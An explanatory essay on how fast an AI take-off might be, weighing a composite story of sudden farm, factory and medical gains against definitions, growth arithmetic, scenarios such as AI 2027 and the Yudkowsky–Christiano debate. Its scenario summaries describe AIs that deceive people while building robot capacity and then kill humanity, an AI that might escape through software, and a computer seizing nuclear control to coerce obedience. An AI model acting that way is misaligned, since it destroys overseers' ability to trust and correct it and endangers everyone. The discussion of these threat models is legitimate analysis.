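# Sudden AI Gains in Farming, Manufacturing and Health Care: The Fast Take-off Story and the Evidence

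## The scenario and the terms used to discuss it

Writers on advanced AI use *take-off* for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. A *fast take-off* lasts days to months, with little visible change in the world beforehand. In a *gradual take-off*, weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest arrive. Researchers have argued since the late 2000s over which to expect, largely because the answer affects how much time people would have to react. The French AI safety centre CeSIA points out in its textbook that a slow take-off would let people find and fix faults in their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful.

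Many stories illustrate fast take-off with one scene, set on farms, in factories and in hospitals. The version below is a composite of these stories.

> A company releases a new AI system in April. By June, farmers are following its planting and feeding plans, and engineers are rebuilding production lines to its designs. In December, the farmers harvest twice as much as usual, the factories make three times as many goods with the same staff, and doctors cure cancers that were fatal in the spring, though nobody had seen gains like these a year earlier.

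### Four claims in one scene

This scene combines four separate claims. The AI system became powerful quickly (*speed*). Its abilities rose far above the earlier trend (*discontinuity*). It helps farms, factories and hospitals at the same time (*breadth*), and the results follow its release within months (*short lag*). Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, although in a story they feel like one event.

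Progress can be very fast without a sudden jump, or discontinuity, although *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse the two ideas. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, gave an example from image generation in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). In 2014 researchers used generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, to make crude black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 they were making faces that looked almost like photographs. Each team made small improvements on the last one's work and used more computing power, and no project leapt far ahead of the rest. This progress was fast but had no discontinuity. It was also narrow, since the programs made pictures and did little for farming.

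The same could happen with far more capable systems. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Even assuming that AI improves continuously, he put the chance of this taking less than a year at about 15%. He called his numbers unsettled, and they are old for this field, but continuous progress can be very fast whatever the exact numbers are.

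A discontinuity can be small. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, defines one in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead people to expect. The group measures the jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. In a field that improves by 1% a year, a one-off gain of 10% is a jump of nearly ten years, and most people outside the field might never notice it. A jump can also stay inside one narrow activity. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast take-off view, cites Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which brought no similar jump in other industries.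 On his account, AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though it added little to earlier AI techniques.

Computers and the internet are the clearest examples of breadth alone. They reached almost every trade, yet Davidson notes that technologies of this kind typically take decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. The composite scene requires a lot of breadth, because advising a farmer, running an assembly line and treating a tumour have little in common. Davidson suggests that AI might do well at some tasks long before others, because it has an advantage where training data are plentiful, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and where mistakes do little harm. Medicine often doesn't meet the last condition.

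Short lag depends on two steps that follow the building of a system, deployment and diffusion. *Deployment* is the system's release for use outside the laboratory that built it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, farms, hospitals and households, including the slow work of buying equipment, retraining staff and changing how work is done. Both steps can be quick for a small gain and slow for an enormous one. For example, a slightly better weather forecast reaches every subscribing farmer on the morning it goes live.

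Davidson separates *capabilities take-off*, the growth in what AI can do, from *impact take-off*, the growth in what AI changes. He roughly guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, but that people would take about ten years to go from using it in 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Both estimates assumed that developers succeed in making AI act as people intend. Use would lag behind ability because adoption ordinarily takes time, workers and organisations that AI would replace would resist it, and people would be reluctant to hand important decisions to machines.

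He also described how the gap could close abruptly. A developer with a very strong system may prefer to use it for its own AI research rather than sell it. If the developer releases AI widely only once that research stops being worthwhile, customers could receive several generations of improvement at once. This is probably the most coherent way to read the April release in the composite. The system surprises farmers, although its developers had watched it improve for months or years, and farmers still have to do the work of adopting it.

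### Three ways to time a take-off

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measures take-off from when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to when it is far more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his three categories: a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On this scale, a transformation that runs from April to December is moderate. Later writers use "fast" more loosely, and many would readily call the composite a fast take-off.

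Bostrom chose his bands with the possible responses in mind. A take-off lasting decades would give governments time to react to each new development and engineers time to test slightly stronger systems one after another, which would be impossible in a take-off lasting hours. But his definition measures only the machine's intelligence, so a fast take-off could finish before anything had changed on farms or in factories and hospitals. The endpoints are also hard to define. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing usages, includes an objection from the researcher Tobias Baumann, who expects AI to pass people in some abilities well before others, so that no single moment counts as "human-level". Baumann would instead track the share of the world's economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out.

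Christiano also defined take-off speed by economic growth in a 2018 blog post, and Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the definition in full on a page for AI Impacts. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow take-off, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. If the one-year doubling comes first, the take-off is fast. Barnett calls a third possibility, in which world output never doubles within a year, "no takeoff". Christiano expects a slow take-off, mainly because he thinks that before any extremely powerful AI exists, a somewhat weaker one will already have changed the world a good deal.

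Doubling times are easier to judge as growth rates. An economy that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives:

| Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Christiano's "slow" take-off includes four years of growth averaging 19%, about six times that rate, which would astonish anyone living through it. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to the word for this reason, since newcomers take "slow" to mean distant or leisurely. Christiano meant a smooth take-off, which could even take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI that is put to work early can help to build the next AI. "Gradual"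 is a little better, though it too can suggest more time than people would have.

The composite fits Christiano's measure awkwardly. Suppose that farming, manufacturing and health care together make up 30% of world output, and that all three triple in a year while everything else stays the same. Total output would rise by 60%, which is unprecedented but well short of a doubling. Most of what people pay for is in sectors the composite leaves out, such as housing, shops, schools and transport.

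*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that smooth progress in AI can also count as a fast take-off. If AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%, total output grows by about 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, 12% in the third, 44% in the fourth and 145% in the fifth. Output rises by only 75% over the first four years, so it doubles in one year before any four-year doubling has finished. That is a fast take-off by Christiano's definition, even though the AI sector never departs from its trend. Someone who watched only national accounts would have about two years of clear warning.

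Yudkowsky expects even less warning than that. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth of around 5% a year right up until an AI ends human life. On that view, powerful AI never produces the abundant harvest, and a lack of visible gains is no evidence of safety.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a different measure in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026. She finds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) and "superintelligence" too vague to time a take-off by, so she looks at progress in physical technology instead. She starts with the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved things such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft over roughly the past 20 years. She then supposes that AI takes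 over all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. If the answer were ten, engineers in 2030 would have the technology that people would otherwise have expected around 2048.

On the fast view, as Cotra describes it, AI systems first spend some months improving AI software while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, including making chips and machines. People would see signs of that in the world before AI could do all of a scientist's work, and the world would then become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect neither, and think that automating research would speed it up modestly or merely keep progress from stalling.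 Cotra suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from disagreement about the speed of take-off, since a six-month lead in AI matters far more if it brings centuries' worth of weapons development.

Her measure comes closer to the composite than Bostrom's or Christiano's, because better harvests and factories do depend on better physical technology. But her list of engineering fields leaves out medicine and crop breeding, where the pace depends largely on how long trials or growing seasons take. It also counts inventions and improvements but not their use, so a new fertiliser process could add decades to the tally in the year chemists perfect it, while farmers still wait for someone to build the plant.

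### Productivity

Evidence about AI at work often comes as a productivity figure, commonly for labour productivity or total factor productivity (TFP). The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines *labour productivity* as real output (the quantity of goods and services, with price changes taken out) divided by the hours worked to produce it. *Total factor productivity* compares output with a wider set of inputs, including machinery and buildings as well as labour. TFP growth is the part of output growth not explained by growth in those inputs. Economists often read TFP as a gauge of technology, but it also rises when management improves or firms gain from operating at a larger scale.

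In the simplest version, TFP growth equals output growth minus the growth of capital and the growth of labour, each multiplied by its share of total cost. Suppose output grows by 4%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital accounts for a third of costs. Labour productivity then grows by about 3%, and TFP grows by 4 − (⅓ × 3) − (⅔ × 1), or about 2.3%. The remaining 0.7 points of labour productivity growth come from the increase in capital per hour worked.

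Factories that triple their output with the same staff have tripled their labour productivity, but we can't tell how their TFP changed because we don't know how many new machines they bought. The harvest is even harder to interpret, because a farmer can raise yield, or output per hectare, by spending more hours and using more fertiliser on the same field, in which case labour productivity may fall. A cure rate measures health, and a hospital can improve it while treating fewer patients per hour.

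## What the stories depict and why writers choose these gains

Most of the stories behind the composite unfold more slowly than it does. Since at least 1950, writers have imagined machines that feed, supply and heal the world. Those who give dates usually leave a year or more between the arrival of a powerful AI and the cures or the robots, and several explain the delay.

### Two older machines

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers, the Machines, run the world economy of 2052 so smoothly that famine and unemployment have disappeared. The plot concerns tiny lapses, including a steel surplus, a canal two months behind schedule and layoffs at a Chinese plant that grows food without soil. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, realizes that the Machines cause these lapses on purpose to ease their opponents out of influential jobs. Food and industry both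 do well, so the story has the breadth of the composite, but it has no launch or surprise. Mathematicians spent several years on an artificial brain, used it to calculate a better one, and reached the Machines after ten such steps.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), adapted into the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970, comes closer to the composite's pace. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, links up with it and uses the missiles to force people to obey. In the film's closing broadcast, it promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. The computer takes power quickly, but the film ends before showing any of these gains.

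### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with a story that has a much more exact timetable. *The Last Invention of Man*, the excerpt published in Nautilus, follows the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. At nine on a Friday morning the team starts up Prometheus, an AI that is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but enormously faster. By two in the afternoon its fifth version far surpasses their benchmarks. That evening they put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings, and it soon earns a million dollars a day.

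The first gains therefore arrive within hours, but only for the Omegas and only online. When they look for something bigger to sell, they choose a digital product because manufacturing is slow. They reject computer games because a game needs full access to the player's computer and Prometheus might use one to escape. They settle on animated series, and their website opens a week after the launch. Three months later it earns more than $100 million a day.

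Physical technology takes much longer. Prometheus finds ways to build far better computer hardware, but the Omegas refuse to give it robotic workshops. Instead, they hire scientists and engineers and pass them its findings disguised as reports from colleagues at other sites. Ordinary research is slowed by trial and error, but Prometheus already knows the next step, so the pace depends on how fast people can learn and build. The new hardware takes up to two years. Companies that the Omegas secretly own then bring out remarkable batteries, solar panels and superconducting wire. Their cancer drug is still only in a Phase II trial, which first tests whether a drug works in a limited group of patients. Over the following years, robots gradually replace most workers in farming, manufacturing, mining and several other trades.

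Some of this delay comes from the Omegas' caution, since they could have moved faster if they had trusted Prometheus with robots or cared less about secrecy. The drug trial is different, because a patient's tumour takes time to respond however quickly the drug was designed. Tegmark gives no figures for harvests or factory output, and the most dramatic early numbers in the story all come from entertainment.

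### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in dated instalments by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research during 2027. In July it releases a cheap, weaker model to the public, and a burst of new apps and video games follows. By December it has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the darker "race" ending, OpenBrain releases its strongest system, Agent-5, in mid-2028.

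The economy then grows at an extraordinary rate, but the physical gains still take time. New medicines appear every week, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though faster than ever, still approves them "excruciatingly" slowly. The United States and China open special economic zones where AI plans production and most permits are no longer needed. People build the factories there, following Agent-5's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. By late 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the AI, which has been deceiving people throughout, kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

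The AI Futures Project also wrote a second ending, which branches off in October 2027. In it, OpenBrain slows down, shuts off the system it can't trust and builds a safer one, and a superhuman AI reaches the public in May 2028. The AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but the group says the bottleneck is physical, since people have to buy and assemble equipment and move machines from place to place. The group estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, based on the million or so cars the country builds monthly. It also projects a million robots a month by mid-2028, only a few months after the conversion begins, which would require either many more factories or robots that are much quicker to make than cars. In the story, AI systems also work as officials at the FDA, and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029.

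The benefits are nearly the same in both endings, so a patient cured in 2029 could not have told from the cure whether the AI meant people well. Neither ending shows a harvest, and better food is only implied by the end of poverty.

Even with its delays, *AI 2027* moves far faster than Tegmark's story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the co-author Scott Alexander says that AI does most of the economy's work by about 2029 in the scenario, some two years after coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially. *AI 2027* defends the pace of its factories with two comparisons. Countries converted car plants to make planes and tanks during the Second World War, and a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It concludes that robots under superhuman management might double their own economy in about a year. The second comparison is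 weaker than it looks, because a car factory doesn't make car factories. It buys steel, tyres and machine tools from thousands of other firms, and those would have to double too.

### Fast growth under a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI back so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the two governments pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. They run millions to billions of these systems under guard, and the systems take over most office work. Alexander contrasts a cure for cancer by 2035 with one by 2050, which he imagines an optimist about ordinary progress would hope for.

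The "slowdown" in this plan is still very fast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33, enough to double output in roughly thirteen and a half months. A footnote in the scenario has world output rising about 200-fold over the 2030s, or around 70% a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

In this story governments limit growth, whereas engineers and regulators did so in the earlier ones. Countries cap growth at one doubling a year and confine the AI-driven part of the economy to special zones that all sides monitor. Alexander gives two reasons for these limits. First, if two countries started at equal size and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times larger after a decade and could easily crush its rival. Second, the technology that cures cancer could also be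 used to make a weapon.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that if AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, it would still transform the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. So even he expects existing technology to spread slowly, and the 85% figure depends on systems well beyond those of 2026.

The dates of these stories compare with the composite as follows.

| Story | AI in use | First gains | Cures |
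|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | April | By December | By December |
| Omega Team | One Friday | The same day, online only | Cancer drug still in trials when last mentioned |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Mid-2028 | 2028 | Most diseases, by late 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | May 2028 | 2028 | Many diseases, 2029 |
| *AI 2040* | Early 2030s | Growth near 85% a year by 2032–33 | Cancer, by 2035 |

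The race ending leaves up to 18 months between the release and the cures, about twice as long as the composite does. This lag is real but very short, and a reader who remembers only the outcome may forget it. That is more likely because a single sentence lists the cures, the end of poverty, world stability and a record stock market, all by 2029.

Other writers have used the same dated format for slower futures. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a "1% AI economy" from 2028 to 2030 and a "10% AI economy" by 2032. In the earlier period, household robots are about as reliable and common as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025. A scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is slower still. Companies find that AI needs customising, security reviews and staff training before it is useful for more than simple jobs such as translation. The economic transformation does not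 arrive on schedule, and investors stop funding ever larger projects. These stories have no dramatic harvest or cure, which may be one reason the faster picture is more familiar.

### Why food, goods and health

Few of these writers explain why they chose these particular gains, so any account of the pattern is partly interpretation. The simplest explanation is that every reader eats, buys things and falls ill. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, which is much harder for most people outside the field to picture than a new medicine. Tegmark's Omegas make a similar choice within their story when they spend part of their profits on schools, health care and affordable housing, and local people agree that someone should have done it long ago. Dario Amodei, a real advocate of AI and head of the AI company Anthropic, states the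 criterion explicitly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He concentrates on the areas with most potential to improve human life directly, and starts with biology and physical health.

Breadth also shows that the AI is general. Readers would take an AI that only doubled wheat yields for a clever farming tool, but if it improves wheat, engines and cancer treatment in the same year, they will probably conclude that it can do almost anything. Tegmark's story gives this reading some support. On its first evening, Prometheus can do only about half of the kinds of task on Mechanical Turk, and two days later it is still a poor film-maker. Its later successes in drugs, batteries, teaching and election campaigns show the reader how much its abilities have broadened. Much of *AI 2027* shows the same generality without farms or factories, through office politics and lobbying, where Agent-5 outdoes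 any human.

In stories that end badly, the gains also make people less wary. In *AI 2027*, the AI safety researchers become a joke because the disasters they predicted have not happened, and in 2029 people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the plot, the AI also has a practical reason to want the industrial boom, because it needs enough robots to do without people before it can strike.

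The deceivers in Tegmark's story, the Omegas, are human. The poorer half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas can win its loyalty and votes with a modest share of their profits. The order is reversed in *Colossus*, where the threats come first and the promise of plenty follows. *AI 2040* depicts abundance without betrayal, so a coming betrayal can't fully explain why writers choose these gains.

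A plot with a betrayal pushes the gains earlier. People have to enjoy the abundance before the AI turns on them, so a writer who has set the catastrophe for 2030 can't leave the cures in clinical trials until 2036. This may or may not have influenced *AI 2027*, which says that its writers were not aiming at any particular ending, and that they wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and began again.

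The speed in these stories comes from an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Tegmark quotes the passage and makes it the Omegas' reason for training Prometheus to program AI systems before anything else. Good's argument does not cover how quickly maize grows, how long concrete takes to set or how many patients a trial needs. A writer who extends the explosion's speed to farms and hospitals is adding a claim that Good did not argue for in that passage. The better stories allow for this difference by including the work of teaching engineers, satisfying regulators and ordering parts.

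People who run or work for AI companies have lately made the picture sound less like fiction. Amodei's essay mentions robotics and manufacturing among the benefits, as well as health. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects some of the growth forecasts. Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. The image is older than these forecasts, since Asimov and Jones wrote decades earlier, but the forecasts give today's novelists and scenario writers something to cite. *AI 2027* opens with predictions by three company heads that AI will match people across the board within five years.

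### What a story can prove

Philosophers and psychologists have warned for decades that a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias", in which people judge how likely a future is partly by how much it resembles the films and novels they know, which leave out dull futures. Hardly any film shows humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or a struggle, yet Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a war in which heroes beat an army of robots. A similar bias could favour the composite, because a farmer's three-year wait for a loan, a permit and a new irrigation pump may be common but would be dull to watch.

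Eliezer Yudkowsky, who himself expects a fast take-off, made a related complaint in a 2007 essay about generalising from fictional evidence. Everything in a story happens because its author decided it would, so a hundred stories in which AI ends hunger are no more evidence that it will than one story is. Stories still shape arguments, because a discussion that starts from *The Terminator* tends to stay close to the film's scenario, even if everyone agrees that the film is nonsense.

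Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the break, which made the break easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

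A long scenario is unlikely to come true in full even if each of its claims is probable. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). The claims in *AI 2027* aren't independent, since a world where AI automates its own research early is also more likely to automate factories early. Their joint probability is therefore higher than the simple product, though it can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim. This objection applies to every detailed story, including the Centre for Future Generations' account of stalled funding, which is also a chain of particular events and equally unlikely to come true in full. The conjunction fallacy is a reason to distrust detail, but it has no bearing on whether take-off will be fast or gradual.

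Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede much of this. They described *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The story takes a year to go from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything. They thought this stretch could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking from about ten weeks to five years.

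They defend their specific predictions by arguing that claims about the future are often too vague to dispute. They wanted to commit themselves publicly so that others could work out years later who was right. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out events as they might unfold, and took comments from more than 100 people. They found that writing out the whole sequence raised questions they had not considered. The delays in the story are probably an example, since saying what happens in October 2028 requires a writer to think about the FDA, while claiming only that AI will transform medicine does not.

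They could also point to a rougher scenario that one of them published in August 2021, which anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. By the group's own account, it got many other things wrong. This record is some evidence in their favor, though people remember the forecasters who did well and forget the rest. The argument from concreteness doesn't answer Bostrom, because a checkable story can still be shaped by what makes good reading. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it engaging, and the group jokes that the fun parts are his.

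The newsletter Faster, Please! argues that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd, and it puts *AI 2040* in that class. This goes too far if the premise affects only part of the story. A reader who doesn't believe in the treaty between Washington and Beijing can still ask whether expert-level AI would bring 85% growth, because the answer doesn't depend on the treaty.

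Planners avoid some of these problems by writing several scenarios and treating none as the forecast. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, offers policymakers a set of futures because the course of AI is so uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations took its methods partly from the energy company Shell, which combines narratives with numerical models of the energy system. Such exercises can show whether a policy would work in different futures, but they give little help in deciding which future will happen.

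*AI 2027* has an advantage over most such stories because its writers later checked its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares each prediction for 2025 with events and estimates how fast the real world was moving relative to the story. Progress on the quantities that could be measured was about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice.

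Individual predictions varied a good deal around the single figure. The authors had predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it at the start.

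The 65% is an average by category. A plain average of all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The forecasters preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was less informative about what AI can do. One measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, was growing at 66% of the pace predicted in the original graph, but that graph contained an error. Against a central forecast from their own model, the figure was 104%. The descriptive predictions were harder to judge. The forecasters counted it as correct that companies now update their models "frequently", and a reader objected that they had never defined the word. They were also grading their own predictions, although they published the list of predictions and results for others to check.

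If the world kept moving at 65% of the story's speed, the take-off that *AI 2027* sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. It has since shortened its timelines in a 2026 update, after lengthening them during 2025, and Kokotajlo has brought forward his median date for AI that can fully automate coding from late 2029. In the July interview he gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research. Alexander, writing the same month, credited *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though as a co-author he is not a neutral judge.

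These grades measure how well the group predicted AI systems, the companies that build them and the money they earn. None of them concerns farms, factories or hospitals, because *AI 2027* depicts no large gains there before 2028. Its first checkable claims of such gains are the weekly medicines and the million robots a month, which come in the second half of 2028, or in 2030 if the whole story runs at 65% of its pace.

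## Arguments for a sudden jump and for gradual progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a sudden jump in two long debates. In 2008 his opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually. In 2018 Paul Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments, and added new ones, in the blog post where he defined a slow take-off. Yudkowsky answered that post almost line by line in September 2021, and the two then argued in a chat room for about two hours and made the exchange public. They had little capable AI to point to at the time, and even disagreed over whether OpenAI's new programming model, Codex, was useful. Much of their argument is therefore about apes, aeroplanes and atomic bombs.

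### Many small steps

Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his position as one in which people invent and improve many technologies over decades, and each one helps others invent the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. The world ends up very different, but nobody can name the day it industrialised. On this view a single project can't easily get far ahead of the rest, because each innovation adds only a little and other people soon copy it or buy it. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years.

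Hanson also thought the first human-like AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. That prediction now looks dated, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But his point about innovation doesn't depend on it, and Christiano made a similar point without assuming brain copies.

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world first because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. He thinks this slightly worse AI would still transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. He imagined AI that brings economic growth of 50% a year, followed some years later by AI that brings 100%. Investors would have reason to fund the weaker AI. If it is worth raising a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth raising half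 as much to train one that could only transform it, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits.

Yudkowsky largely accepts the first premise but thinks it proves very little. An hour before physicists in Chicago got the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost did, and it was useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes didn't fly 80% as well. He rejects the second premise, arguing that a product with 95% of the ideas need not have even 10% of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

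Christiano replied that jumps like these happen where few people are working. In his account, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory took over from the individual programmers who had written the best earlier Go programs. Even so, he thought the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress. He guessed that in 2021 the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions before any decisive system appeared, and he thought people would have found most of the easy improvements by then.

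In a comment the next day, Yudkowsky objected that a well-funded field can still neglect the idea that matters. In 1903, many people were spending money on ways to travel, but very few on powered aeroplanes. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something that people could know but few do, and argued that Christiano's picture leaves no room for secrets about AI. He cited Covid-19 as an example of the world badly neglecting a profitable opportunity, since nobody had vaccine factories ready when the pandemic began. He conceded that AI might turn out like chip-making, where thousands of small improvements add up, but thought Christiano had assumed this without showing it.

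The argument from crowding has a weakness, because whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary, and someone who draws it after the event can explain away almost any jump. But Christiano did say he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's most important example comes from evolution. Chimpanzees and people have very similar brains, and a fairly small number of genetic changes separates them, but only people have built spaceships. According to Astral Codex Ten, chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and people have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but the second led to mathematics, guns and nuclear bombs. OpenAI increased the number of parameters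 (the values a model adjusts in training) about a hundredfold between its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. On this argument, most increases of that size might bring modest gains, and then one might produce an AI that can take over the world.

In the same post, Scott Alexander uses the comparison to make a crude estimate of the timescale, though he calls the calculation very forced. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and AI research is about 70 years old. If the two histories ran in proportion, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor would correspond to about one year of AI research. An AI at the chimpanzee's level could hardly double the world economy in that year, so the take-off would be fast by Christiano's definition.

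Christiano agrees that the example is awkward for him but thinks it has a simple explanation. Natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, and a chimpanzee gained little from being better at science or technology. Easy changes that would have greatly improved those abilities therefore went unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies are unlikely to overlook easy improvements in this way, because they are looking for anything that makes their systems more useful.

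Yudkowsky answered that the example also shows what is possible. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip flint axes and outwit rivals, and the same brains could later design nuclear power stations, with some help from inventions such as writing. He argued that because natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, there must be some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind that opens up a huge range of abilities at once. AI researchers might come across an equivalent. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a post about Christiano's reply, thought such simple changes likely existed and that the question was whether human researchers would fail to find the equivalent for AI.

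They probably would not miss a change that quickly improved sales or test scores. They could miss one that looked unpromising until several parts were in place, but we can't learn from the history of apes whether AI has any changes of that kind. The example shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that it is especially likely. Alexander came to much the same view, and wrote that Christiano had convinced him not to give the comparison much weight.

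### A missing insight

If some special ingredient separates people from chimpanzees, AI may be missing one too. Christiano called this the "secret sauce" argument and said he didn't know of many inventions that had worked that way. Yudkowsky listed several, including nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. He thought only DeepMind knew how to combine many existing ideas into such a complicated system.

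Christiano thought that large improvements from one idea are common in individual projects but rare at the frontier, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He said that transformers do not cause a large jump on the usual graphs of progress. He also guessed that AlphaFold 2 had little economic value, though he admitted that he had no idea what it was good for.

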